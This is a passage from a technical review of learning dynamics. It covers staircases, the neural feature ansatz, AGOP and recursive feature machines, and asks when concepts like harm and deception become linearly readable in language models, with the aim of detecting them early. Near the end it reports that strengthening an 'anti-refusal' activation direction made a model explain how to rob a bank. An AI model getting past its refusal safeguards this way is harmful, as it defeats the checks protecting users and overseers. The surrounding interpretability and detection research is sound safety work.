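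The order also depends on the training method. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), a network trained on small random batches learned five modes in the same order as with full gradient descent but took longer to learn each one. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) shows that sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, can amplify weak features before strong ones. Language models usually train with optimisers such as Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. If every mode had its own weights, Adam would move them all at about the same speed, and strong modes would lose much of their head start. In a real network, many modes share each weight, so the effect is probably weaker.

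### When no single input carries the signal

The linear theory can't explain how a network learns XOR, such as the rule that exposing a friend or protecting a criminal is wrong. Neither the action nor the person correlates with the label by itself, so s is zero and a linear network never starts to learn. A non-linear network can learn such rules from higher-order correlations, but these give a much weaker signal at the start of training.

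*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) measures how much weaker. In its simplest case, the label depends on one hidden direction in a d-dimensional input, and a single neuron has to learn that direction. The overlap m between the neuron's direction and the hidden one is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are identical. A random start gives an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000.

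The information exponent k is the lowest power of m that appears in the loss near m = 0. For normally distributed inputs, k is 1 if the label is a sigmoid function of z, the input's component along the hidden direction. It is 2 if the label is z² and 3 if the label is z³ − 3z. The slope that moves the neuron towards the hidden direction is proportional to m^(k−1). If k = 1, the slope is at full strength from the start, but if k = 3 and d = 1,000, it starts at about a thousandth of that.

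A rough calculation turns this into a number of examples. Let the network take steps of size δ/d, each on a new example. A step adds about δm^(k−1)/d to the overlap in the right direction, plus a random amount of about δ/d. After T steps, the random part has grown to about δ√T/d, which stays below the initial overlap only if δ is at most √(d/T). With steps of that size, the systematic part becomes as large as the initial overlap after about

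T ≈ d^(k−1)

examples. Ben Arous and colleagues proved this threshold, up to logarithmic factors, for exponents of 3 and above. For exponents of 1 and 2, the thresholds are about d and d ln d.

Once the overlap is clearly above zero, the rest of training takes only about d more examples. When d = 1,000 and the exponent is 3, the network uses around 99.9% of its data to reach that point, and the remaining 0.1% raises the overlap nearly to its maximum. A plot of the loss alone would show a long flat line and then a sudden drop.

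### Staircases

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to labels that depend on several inputs. Take inputs that are each 1 or −1, and compare two targets:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₁x₂x₃x₄

Both functions depend on the same four inputs, but the longer one is much easier to learn. At the start, the gradient contains a strong signal for x₁. Once the network has learned x₁, the term x₁x₂ gives it a strong signal for x₂, and each later term does the same for the next input. The single product has no lower-order terms, so the network has to find all four inputs at once from a signal of size d^(−3/2), which is about 1/32,000 for d = 1,000.

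The leap complexity of a target is the largest number of new inputs that any one term introduces, when the terms are arranged in the order that makes this number smallest. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the single product. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a network that sees each example once needs about d^(L−1) examples to learn a target of leap L, and never fewer than about d. The table gives these numbers for d = 1,000, ignoring constants. Its second column gives the number of examples needed with fixed features, d^k.

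| Highest-order term k | Fixed features | Feature learning, one leap of k | Feature learning, full staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 million | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1,000 |

(The 7,000 is the d ln d of the information exponent. For a leap of 2, the conjecture gives d up to logarithmic factors.)

In one experiment with d = 100, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on a target with products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, each containing the one before. The loss fell in four drops. The lengths of the long plateaus between them matched the predicted d³ steps for each leap of 4 and d⁴ steps for the final leap of 5.

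Their proof is narrower than the conjecture. It covers two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, trained one layer at a time, and shows sequential learning only when each leap is at least as large as the last. For inputs of ±1, the conjecture must exclude some rare combinations of coefficients for which it is known to fail.

The staircase matters for safety concepts because language contains many partial cues. Most betrayals are wrong and most acts of protection are right, so a model can learn a partial rule from the verb alone. Learning that rule first makes it easier to learn the full rule, which also depends on who is being betrayed.

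### Reusing data and changing the loss

These sample counts depend heavily on the assumption that the network sees each example only once. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer networks on the target z³ − 3z, using 15,000 examples with d = 5,000. A network given fresh data at each step learned nothing, while one that took two steps on the same batch found the hidden direction.

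The first step makes the weights depend on each example's label. When an example is reused, the neuron's response already depends on that label, so the second gradient contains powers of the label as well as the label itself. For example, the label z³ − 3z is uncorrelated with z, but its cube is correlated with z, since the average of (z³ − 3z)³·z is 324. The result disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing data could help only to a limited extent. Reusing data does not help with every target. If the label is the same for z and −z, so is every power of it, which means that none of them correlates with z, and neither network found the direction in any fixed number of steps.

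Changing the loss can have the same effect. At the start of training, the network's updates depend on the slope of the loss at an output of zero. For a squared loss, this slope is the label with its sign reversed, but for a loss that limits the influence of large errors, it is a non-linear function of the label. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a suitable loss, a two-layer network can learn most polynomials of a few hidden directions from roughly d examples. The first layer must train long enough to suppress noise, but not so long that all neurons line up with the strongest direction. The theorem excludes targets that still have a staircase structure after the labels are transformed. *The Generative Leap* (2025) defines a version of leap complexity that allows such transformations, and proves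 that this version is never larger than the original.

The results are less encouraging when a network must learn a very large number of features, as a language model must. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) shows that transforming the labels again reduces the number of examples needed to about d when the target has a few hidden directions. When the target is a sum of many features, however, learning the sum is harder than learning each feature separately, even for algorithms that can transform the labels.

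Yes-or-no concepts probably benefit less. If a label takes only the values 1 and −1, any function of it can be written as a constant plus a multiple of the label, so transforming it reveals no new correlation. The product x₁x₂x₃ would keep its leap of 3. Next-token prediction is different because there are tens of thousands of possible labels, and one concept may affect many of them. Language models also see most of their text only once or a few times, although popular passages recur. It's therefore unclear which set of sample counts is closer to pretraining, and the higher ones should not be taken as lower bounds.

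### Stepwise learning in non-linear and deeper networks

Saxe and colleagues already found in 2013 that their formula roughly fitted a network with a non-linear hidden layer, but warned that this probably depended on the task. Recent work has extended the approach. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, replace the two-layer non-linear network with a simpler one. For the product of two inputs, scaled to have an average square of 1, its loss is

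½(1 − c·b·a₁·a₂)²

where a₁ and a₂ are the weights on the two inputs, b is the weight on their product, and c is a constant. The linear network multiplied two growing weights and this one multiplies three, so the start is even slower. The constant c also shrinks with the variance of the inputs. If both have a variance of 0.01, it is proportional to 0.1 for a single input and 0.01 for the product.

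The simpler network predicted when real two-layer networks would learn a range of targets, including that the product of two different inputs takes √2 times as long to learn as the square of one input. It also reproduced the steps for staircases of up to three terms. Turnbull and colleagues did not derive the simpler network through a rigorous chain of approximations, and they call the agreement surprising. The simpler network is less accurate on targets where individual neurons specialise strongly.

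In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) proved how long the first plateau lasts in deep networks. The time is proportional to 1/Γ, where Γ is the length of the vector E[yx] and plays the role of s. It also depends on how many layers start with small weights of size ε. The time grows as ln(1/ε) with two such layers and as ε^(−(r−2)) with r ≥ 3. For ε = 0.01, these factors are about 5 with two small layers and 10,000 with four.

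Rawal and DeWeese also found that when a network with a single output learns a target containing several features, all of the features leave the first plateau together. This is consistent with one-by-one learning, because with one output E[yxᵀ] has only one row and therefore only one mode. A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, so it can have many modes of different strengths.

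Depth can also make features emerge in sequence. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) replaces gradient descent with a procedure that builds the network one layer at a time. Each layer selects the features whose squares correlate most with the label, and the next layer selects from non-linear combinations of these. A feature emerges once this correlation exceeds the sampling noise, which scales as √(D/n), where n is the number of examples and D measures how many candidate features there are. A feature with half the correlation therefore needs four times as many examples.

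In the test case, the label depends on products of hidden variables that are themselves products of inputs. With d = 100, a method with fixed features would need on the order of d⁴, or 100 million, examples, while the layered procedure needs about d^2.5, or 100,000. On photographs of animals and vehicles, features emerged near the predicted numbers of examples. But the procedure imitates only the early phase of training, and it predicts how much data a feature requires, not the training step at which it appears. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports that nobody had yet proved that deeper non-linear networks move from plateau to plateau throughout training.

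### Harm early, deception late

These results support a rough prediction that the mode for harm is strong and of order one. Words such as "bomb" or "poison" are fairly common, each is informative by itself, and they change the odds of many words that follow. However, harm is already partly readable in untrained networks, and the moral-content probes on OLMo-2 cannot confirm the prediction because their word-only baselines are strong.

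The model should acquire a truth feature later, because it has to learn a fact before it can separate the true version of a statement from a false one, and many facts appear rarely in the training data. Knowing whether a claim is true may also do little to help the model predict text, since a passage often continues in much the same way after a false claim as after a true one.

Deception combines several things. Let b be 1 if a speaker believes a claim and −1 if they disbelieve it, let c be 1 if they assert it and −1 if they deny it, and let i be 1 if they intend to mislead and −1 if they do not. Count a case as deceptive when statement and belief conflict and the speaker intends to mislead. The label is then

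¼(1 − bc)(1 + i) = ¼(1 + i − bc − bci)

The function for deception has a leap of 2, even though it contains a product of three inputs, because the term i stands alone, bc adds two new inputs, and bci adds none. By the conjecture of Abbe and colleagues, a leap of 2 needs hardly more training than a leap of 1, so combining belief, statement and intent does not by itself make a network learn deception very late.

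The expansion also predicts a misleading intermediate stage, in which the network has learned only i, the intent to mislead, but a deception probe already appears to work. If all eight combinations are equally common, a probe that reads only intent scores an AUROC of 0.83, well above the usual threshold of 0.70. The test set has to include speakers who intend to mislead but happen to say what they believe to catch this. The same probe would score 0.5 if tested only on speakers who intend to mislead.

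Two other factors should delay deception more. First, belief and intent are not inputs, so the model has to infer them from context in earlier layers, and it may have to learn each of those features before it can learn deception. Second, deception is rare. Suppose that harm affects the next words in one passage out of 100 and deception in one out of 10,000, with equal effect. Under the linear theory, deception takes 100 times as long to learn. If harm became readable at step 1,000, deception would become readable at step 100,000, and a concept ten times rarer than deception would not become readable within the 143,000 steps of a Pythia run. The frequencies are invented, and the calculation assumes plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate.

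### Assumptions that language models break

Most of the sample counts assume that the inputs are independent and either normally distributed or equally likely to be 1 and −1. Text doesn't fit these assumptions, which can make learning much easier. Take the product x₁x₂x₃ again, but let each input be 1 in three quarters of the examples, so that its mean is 0.5. The covariance between the product and x₁ is now 0.5² − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.19, where it was zero for balanced inputs. This gives the network a signal to learn x₁ first. Shi and colleagues relied on similar input structure, in which each relevant pattern correlated with the label by itself. They proved that with uniformly random patterns, no efficient algorithm in a broad class that includes ordinary gradient descent could do even slightly better than chance. Networks may therefore learn high-order safety concepts much earlier than the table for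 balanced inputs implies.

The theories also assume supervised training on the label whose features the network has to find. A language model gets no labels for harm or deception during pretraining, so gradient descent strengthens a direction for harm only to the extent that the direction helps predict the next token or correlates with something that does. Word-embedding models, where counts of which words occur together serve as the target, come closer to this situation.

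For a language model, then, s has to describe the link between a concept and the text that follows it. One could estimate s from a labelled corpus by multiplying the share of passages that contain the concept by the average shift in next-token frequencies when the concept is present. Ranking concepts by this estimate would predict the order in which the model acquires them, and probes trained on successive checkpoints could then test that prediction.

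## What do the gradient outer product and the neural feature ansatz explain?

The solvable models of the last section predict the order in which features appear, but mostly for very simple networks. Other researchers study which directions each layer amplifies in ordinary trained networks. Their main proposal is the neural feature ansatz, a conjecture that a layer amplifies the directions to which the network's output is most sensitive. It often fits trained networks well, and it has led to a practical method for finding concepts in language models. But it can't predict when a concept becomes linearly readable, because amplification and sensitivity change together during training and the ansatz doesn't specify how fast.

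### Measuring what a function depends on

Let f be a function of a vector h, which can be a network's input or the activation at some layer. The gradient ∇f(h) lists how fast the output changes with each entry of h. Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose gives a square matrix, and the average of these matrices over n examples is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

AGOP = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

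For a direction z of length 1, zᵀ(AGOP)z is the average squared slope of f along z. It is zero if small moves along z never change the output, and largest when z is the matrix's top eigenvector. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. For a network with several outputs, the AGOP is the sum of the matrices for each output.

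The weights have a matching description. A layer with weight matrix W turns h into Wh, and the squared length of Wz is zᵀWᵀWz, so the matrix WᵀW records how strongly the layer amplifies each direction. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that in a trained network the two matrices are proportional. Later papers allow a power s > 0:

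WᵀW ∝ AGOPˢ

This is the neural feature ansatz. The gradients in it are those of the network's output with respect to the layer's input. Raising the AGOP to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. (This s is unrelated to the gap between probe scores and to the strength of a mode.)

### A product of two inputs

Suppose x has 100 entries, each 1 or −1 at random, and f(x) = x₁x₂. This is the XOR rule again, with 98 irrelevant inputs added. The slope of f is x₂ along the first coordinate, x₁ along the second and zero along the rest. The outer product therefore has x₂² = 1 and x₁² = 1 on its diagonal and x₁x₂ in the two places beside them. Since x₁x₂ averages to zero,

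AGOP = diag(1, 1, 0, …, 0)

The AGOP picks out the two relevant inputs perfectly, but a linear probe on x has an AUROC of 0.5, as it did for XOR. The AGOP shows which directions a function depends on, and a function can depend on a direction without being linearly readable from it.

An AGOP with a single direction doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the concept either. Let f = z², where z is the input's component along a direction u and is as often negative as positive. The gradient is 2zu, so the AGOP is a multiple of uuᵀ and its only direction is u. But a linear probe along u reads z, which is as likely to be high as low when z² is large, so the probe can't detect when f is large.

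Conversely, a probe can read a concept well along a direction that the output doesn't depend on, even though the AGOP is zero along that direction. Shafran and Geva's results suggest that this is common in language models.

The ansatz does help explain what becomes linearly readable in the next layer. In the kernel regime, 3,584 random neurons were too few for the product of two inputs out of 100 to be read linearly from their outputs. If training first shrinks the weights on the 98 irrelevant inputs to almost nothing, the neurons respond only to x₁ and x₂, and ten neurons are nearly always enough to make the product linearly readable. This follows from combining the ansatz with the earlier calculation for random neurons, and is not a theorem about trained networks.

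The neurons' non-linearity is essential here, because amplification alone does nothing for the best possible probe. If W is invertible, it turns the difference between the class averages from Δμ into WΔμ and the covariance from Σ into WΣWᵀ. The squared gap becomes

(WΔμ)ᵀ(WΣWᵀ)⁻¹(WΔμ) = ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ

which is what it was before, so the AUROC is the same too. A probe with few labels or a penalty on its weights does benefit, since it finds large differences more easily than small ones. So on its own, amplifying a direction should reduce the number of labels a probe needs to read a concept without raising the best score it can reach.

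### How well the ansatz fits

Radhakrishnan and colleagues first tested the ansatz on networks that classify photographs of faces. For four attributes (smiling, neckties, rosy cheeks and a five o'clock shadow), the correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP in the first layer was between 0.970 and 0.998. The median correlation was above 0.85 in networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons that they trained on 121 tabular datasets. *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) describes the two matrices as highly correlated in all layers of many kinds of trained networks, including image networks and GPT-style language models.

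On the tabular datasets, Radhakrishnan and colleagues initialized the first layer close to zero and subtracted every layer's initial weights before computing WᵀW. The correlations therefore compare the AGOP with what training added to the weights. In an ordinary network, the random initial weights also contribute to WᵀW, and their contribution is unrelated to the task. Consistent with this, the fit was better in networks initialized near zero than in those initialized with large weights.

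The ansatz also implies that a network will amplify a misleading cue if its output depends on that cue. In one experiment, a network learned to detect lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but its AGOP and first-layer weights both emphasized the pixels around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.66%, while doing the same with the eyes lowered it by 27.22%. By the same reasoning, a network that learns to flag harmful requests from examples full of weapon vocabulary would amplify whatever direction distinguishes that vocabulary.

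### Why the weights line up with the gradients

Some of the agreement is built in. The output depends on h only through Wh, which is the layer's pre-activation (the numbers it computes before applying its non-linear function). Write g for the gradient of the output with respect to Wh. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to h is Wᵀg, so

AGOP = WᵀKW

where K is the average of ggᵀ over the data. The weights W appear on both sides of the ansatz. If K were the identity matrix, the ansatz would hold exactly for any weights, including random ones.

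To find out how much of the fit comes from this, Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network on a sum of products of neighbouring inputs. Its K was far from the identity, with eigenvalues whose standard deviation was 5.9 times their mean, yet the correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP was 0.93. When they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the correlation fell to 0.53. A correlation of 0.53 therefore requires no relation between W and K. The increase from 0.53 to 0.93 comes from an alignment between the weights and the vectors g, which they call the pre-activation tangent features.

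Gradient descent produces this alignment because it builds the weight changes out of the same vectors. A training step on one example changes W by

ΔW = −η · r · g hᵀ

where η is the learning rate and r is the slope of the loss at the current output. Write c for −ηr. With only this one example, K = ggᵀ, and the two matrices computed from the change in weights are

ΔWᵀΔW = c²|g|² hhᵀ and ΔWᵀKΔW = c²|g|⁴ hhᵀ

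These are exactly proportional. With many examples and many steps, the vectors g differ and keep changing, so the match becomes approximate. Beaglehole and colleagues proved a version for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. As the dimension grows, the two matrices start out changing in the same way, under some assumptions about the network's non-linearity and the target.

In their experiments, the correlation computed from the weight changes alone was close to 1 early in training. The correlation computed from the full weights rose later, once the changes had outgrown the random starting values. The gap between the two was largest early in training and in deeper layers, including in a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare. They also designed a training rule that normalises the gradient in each layer, which strengthened the alignment and improved the features.

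This explanation gives little hope of using the alignment to time when a concept is learned, because the alignment applies to whatever gradient descent is teaching the network at that moment, whether a useful feature or the noise in a small dataset. A rising correlation in a language model would show that a layer has moved far from its random start, but not whether it had just learned to represent harm, truth or grammar.

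### Deep linear networks

Saxe and colleagues' linear network makes the same point exactly. Recall that one of its modes has a weight p into the hidden layer and an equal weight q out of it, so the network has learned a strength of a = pq = p². Along this mode, WᵀW for the first layer is p² = a. The output has a slope of a, so the AGOP is a². Hence

WᵀW = AGOP^(1/2)

With L layers instead of two, and a weight of p in each, the slope is p^L and the AGOP is p^(2L). The first layer still has WᵀW = p², which is now the AGOP raised to the power 1/L.

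Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved this for deep linear networks with any number of modes, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof requires the layers to start balanced, which generalizes the condition p = q. If they start unbalanced, weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, removes the imbalance at an exponential rate. The match took longer to develop in deeper networks.

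In one experiment with five linear layers, the cosine similarity between the two sides of the ansatz, which is 1 when the two matrices are proportional, rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 afterwards. The two matrices look alike even before training because taking a fifth root pushes the eigenvalues closer together and the random initial weights amplify all directions about equally. A high similarity alone therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

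In the balanced case, the relation holds throughout training, whether a mode has reached a thousandth of its final strength or the network has learned it completely. The growth equation from the last section determines when the network learns a mode. It contains the learning rate and the strength of the association in the data, neither of which appears in the ansatz.

### A perfect fit that breaks the ansatz

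With non-linear neurons, the ansatz can fail for every power. Tansley and colleagues consider the target

f(x) = [x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊

where [x]₊ is the ReLU function and the inputs fall equally often in each of the four quadrants. Two neurons can compute this target exactly, one for each input. Their weight matrix is the identity, so WᵀW is the identity as well.

The slope along x₁ is 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the same goes for x₂. Each slope squared averages 1/2. The product of the two slopes is 1 only when both inputs are positive, so it averages 1/4:

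AGOP = [½ ¼; ¼ ½]

The matrix [1/2, 1/4; 1/4, 1/2] (the semicolon separates the rows) has eigenvalue 3/4 along (1, 1) and 1/4 along (1, −1). No positive power makes these eigenvalues equal, so the average gradient outer product (AGOP) can't be proportional to the identity, even though the network fits the target perfectly.

Despite this failure, the cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.89 for s = 1 and 0.97 for s = ½, which would count as good agreement in most experiments. Adding a third neuron that receives x₁ + x₂ but has an output weight of zero makes the ansatz hold exactly with s = 1, without changing the function. Whether the ansatz holds can therefore depend on weights that have no effect on the output.

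Another of their examples concerns the AGOP itself. The function is x₂ + cos(n²x₁)/n, with n = 10 and x₁ spread evenly between −π and π. The cosine term never exceeds 0.1 in size, so a model that ignored x₁ would be nearly right. But the term oscillates so fast that the average squared slope is 50 along x₁ and only 1 along x₂. A direction can therefore dominate the AGOP because the output changes rapidly along it, even if that direction contributes little to the output.

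### An equation that holds at the end of training

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the conjecture with a relation that the weights must satisfy once training has settled. They assume weight decay, which adds (λ/2)|W|² to the loss. At convergence, the gradient of this total with respect to W is zero:

λW + (1/n) Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ = 0

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss on example i with respect to Whᵢ. Multiply from the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀgᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the activation hᵢ, written ∇ℓᵢ. Rearranging gives

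WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ ∇ℓᵢ hᵢᵀ

and this is the whole proof. The right-hand side is large along directions in which the activations are already large and in which making them larger would lower the loss. It needs no power that depends on the number of layers. In networks with five hidden layers that Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained on digits and small photographs, it generally matched the final weights better than the AGOP did.

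They also built a dataset on which the two disagree. Each input has four entries. All but about one in 100,000 inputs are exactly (1, 1, 0, 0), and the rest take random values of 0, 1 or 2. The target is

0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

At the common input, the slope is 0.02 along x₁ and x₂. It is zero along x₃ and x₄, because they are multiplied together and both are zero there. The average squared slope is therefore about 0.0004 along x₁ and 0.00002 along x₃, where only the rare inputs contribute. The weights, however, are larger for x₃ and x₄, because a coefficient of 1 requires larger weights than a coefficient of 0.02. After a million training steps, the theorem's matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with WᵀW, while the AGOP's was below 0.068.

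Deception may resemble x₃x₄ in this example. If it matters a lot in a few passages and not at all in the others, a direction that the weights amplify strongly could be nearly absent from an AGOP averaged over ordinary text. This extrapolates from a network with four inputs, but it suggests that anyone using the AGOP to look for a rare concept should average over passages that contain it.

The theorem has a serious limit as a theory of timing. Before convergence the gradient isn't zero, and the same algebra then gives

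−(1/nλ) Σ ∇ℓᵢ hᵢᵀ = WᵀW − (1/λ) Wᵀ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the total loss that remains. Boix-Adsera and colleagues used λ = 0.0001, which multiplies the remaining gradient by 10,000. Even a small gradient can then swamp WᵀW. In their experiments, the correlation between the two sides was low for most of training and rose sharply to almost 1 near the end, and they name this as a limitation for studying how features evolve. Developers usually end the pretraining of a language model while its loss is still falling, so the theorem may not describe even the last checkpoint well.

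### Learning features without a neural network

The AGOP can be computed for any function with a gradient, so it can add feature learning to methods that don't learn features themselves. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used it to build the recursive feature machine (RFM), which learns from inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ as follows.

1. Set a matrix M to the identity, so that all directions count equally.
2. Compute the similarity K(x, z) = exp(−γ√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))) for every pair of training inputs, where γ is a constant, and collect the results in a matrix K.
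3. Solve α = K⁻¹y. The function f(x) = Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x) now gives the right label for every training input.
4. Compute the AGOP of f over the training inputs.
5. Replace M with AGOPˢ and go back to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 are ordinary kernel regression, where the features are fixed, as they are in a network in the kernel regime. Steps 4 and 5 change the features. If f varies little along some direction, M shrinks differences along it, so two inputs that differ only in that direction count as nearly identical in the next round. The original algorithm uses s = 1, but a power of ½ has since become common, as *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) notes. An RFM has no neurons and no weights trained by gradient descent.

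The RFM averaged 85.4% accuracy on the 121 tabular datasets, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel with M fixed and 79.4% for neural networks. The RFM also finds features similar to a neural network's. On 12 face-classification tasks, the top eigenvector of M had a correlation above 0.99 with the top eigenvector of WᵀW from the network's first layer. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the AGOP with their theorem's matrix, average accuracy on 120 datasets was 85.2%, compared with 85.1% with the AGOP, so accuracy is not a reason to prefer either matrix.

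The next test was parity, the product of k inputs out of 50. The RFM found the relevant inputs within five rounds, using 500 examples for k = 2, 5,000 for k = 3 and 50,000 for k = 4. As a rule of thumb, a method with fixed features needs d^k examples, where d is the number of inputs, which gives 2,500, 125,000 and 6.25 million. The comparison is rough because the rule ignores constant factors, but the saving clearly grows with k. With only 25,000 examples for k = 4, the version based on the theorem learned suddenly, as a neural network does on the same kind of task.

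An RFM can start from a poor fit because slopes may reveal the relevant directions before the predictions are accurate. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves this for targets that depend on a few hidden directions. The first round of kernel regression recovers only the low-degree part of the target, but its AGOP already identifies the directions. A direction missing from the low-degree part would produce little slope, so partial cues probably help an RFM for the same reason a staircase helps a network. In *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025), a version that draws fresh data each round learned the hidden directions gradually over ten rounds.

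### A sudden jump with gradual features

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained RFMs on arithmetic modulo 61 (finding the remainder when a + b is divided by 61). Neural networks can learn such tasks abruptly, long after they fit their training data, a pattern called grokking. The RFM did the same. For the first eight rounds, its accuracy on new pairs of numbers was near zero and its test loss hardly changed. Within a few more rounds, accuracy reached 100%. The training loss was zero in every round, so it could not be used to predict the jump.

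The features themselves changed gradually. The matrix M developed blocks with a striped pattern, in which the entries along each diagonal are equal. Mallinar and colleagues measured how close M was to this pattern and how similar it was to the AGOP of the finished model. Both measures rose almost steadily from the first rounds. The researchers also showed that the pattern is sufficient for learning the task. An ordinary kernel method learned it easily after they transformed the inputs with random matrices of this striped form. Neural networks trained on the task developed the same stripes, and both measures rose gradually in them too.

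For safety concepts, this means that features may be growing even while the accuracy curve is flat. But both measures depend on knowing the result in advance. One compares M with a pattern that the researchers found by looking at successful models, and nobody knows the equivalent pattern for deception. The other requires the finished model, which a developer who wants a warning during training doesn't have yet.

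The number of rounds doesn't translate into training steps either, because each round of an RFM fits the training data completely before changing the features, whereas a network changes its features while it fits the data. Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, found that RFMs did worse than neural networks on arithmetic tasks when some training labels were wrong, some kinds of example were rare, or the numbers had a complicated encoding. Transforming the labels closed some or all of the gap. Labels for safety concepts are often noisy and positive examples are often rare, so an RFM may be a poor model of how a network would learn those concepts.

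### Concept directions in finished language models

In February 2026, *Science* published a study by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin that used RFMs to find concepts in language models. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, they searched for 512 concepts of five kinds: fears, experts, moods, places and personas. For "conspiracy theorist", they collected the model's activations on 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 others, and trained RFMs to tell the two sets apart. Strengthening the direction they found made the model answer in the tone of a conspiracy theorist, and strengthening an "anti-refusal" direction made a model explain how to rob a bank.

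The preprint *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it on safety-related benchmarks. For each layer, the method trains an RFM on activations at the prompt's last token and takes the top eigenvectors of the resulting AGOP as concept directions. It then measures how far each activation lies along these directions and trains a final classifier on the measurements from all layers. As few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough. For steering, the method uses the top direction at every layer.

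The RFM is non-linear, so a high score from an RFM detector does not by itself show that a concept is linearly readable. But if the final classifier is a linear regression, the whole detector is a weighted sum of activations from all layers. The table gives F1 scores for this version on two Llama models. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are positive with the share of positives that are flagged, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

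| Benchmark | Model | RFM directions, linear readout | Regression directions, linear readout | Asking the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 8B | 0.815 | 0.798 | 0.575 |
| AgentHarm | 70B | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.426 |
| ToxicChat (toxic messages) | 8B | 0.645 | 0.687 | 0.426 |
| ToxicChat | 70B | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.588 |
| TruthGen (truthful answers) | 8B | 0.890 | 0.884 | 0.845 |
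| TruthGen | 70B | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.892 |

In every row, reading the activations is more accurate than asking the model. The difference was larger still on HaluEval, a test for made-up answers. The linear readout of RFM directions was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the 8B model itself and 65.2% for GPT-4o. UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* quotes the researchers' conclusion that "the models know more than they express in responses".

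The RFM itself adds less, since directions from plain linear regression did better in three of the six rows and the differences were small throughout. The RFM's advantage was clearest when the detector could use only one layer. On AgentHarm with the 70B model, it scored 0.850 and linear regression scored 0.669. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, used no RFMs. They generated pairs of stories that express a concept or its opposite, and took the difference between the average activations. The resulting directions, for 1,036 alignment-relevant concepts in six models, also detected their concepts in chats and web text. The existence of such directions therefore doesn't depend on the AGOP, and finding them doesn't test the ansatz.

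The study also computes a different AGOP from the one in the ansatz. The ansatz concerns the gradient of the language model's output, whereas the study uses the gradient of an RFM detector's prediction of a label that the researchers supplied. The detector's AGOP shows which directions in the activations that prediction depends on.

The results also don't show when the directions formed, because the models in the benchmark tests had already finished pretraining and instruction tuning. A harm direction that formed in the first thousand steps of pretraining would give the same scores as one that formed in the last week of post-training. Beaglehole and colleagues write that "it remains mysterious how these linear structures arise in training". Finding out when they arise would require training the same detectors, with the same prompts and labels, on a series of checkpoints.

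## Do representations change before the loss, the outputs or a probe show it?

A network's internal features can change long before its loss falls or its outputs improve. Theorists have proved this for simple networks, and similar gaps appear early in the training of language models. There is much less evidence that features change before a probe can detect it, and developers would need such a change for an early warning. The language-model experiments used grammar, word statistics and other simple tasks, so applying their results to harm or deception is an inference.

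### Features that align while the loss is flat

Saxe and colleagues' two-layer linear network has learned a mode once the product of its weights into and out of the hidden layer, pq, reaches the mode's strength s. While pq is still tiny, the growth equations reduce to

τ dp/dt = s·q and τ dq/dt = s·p

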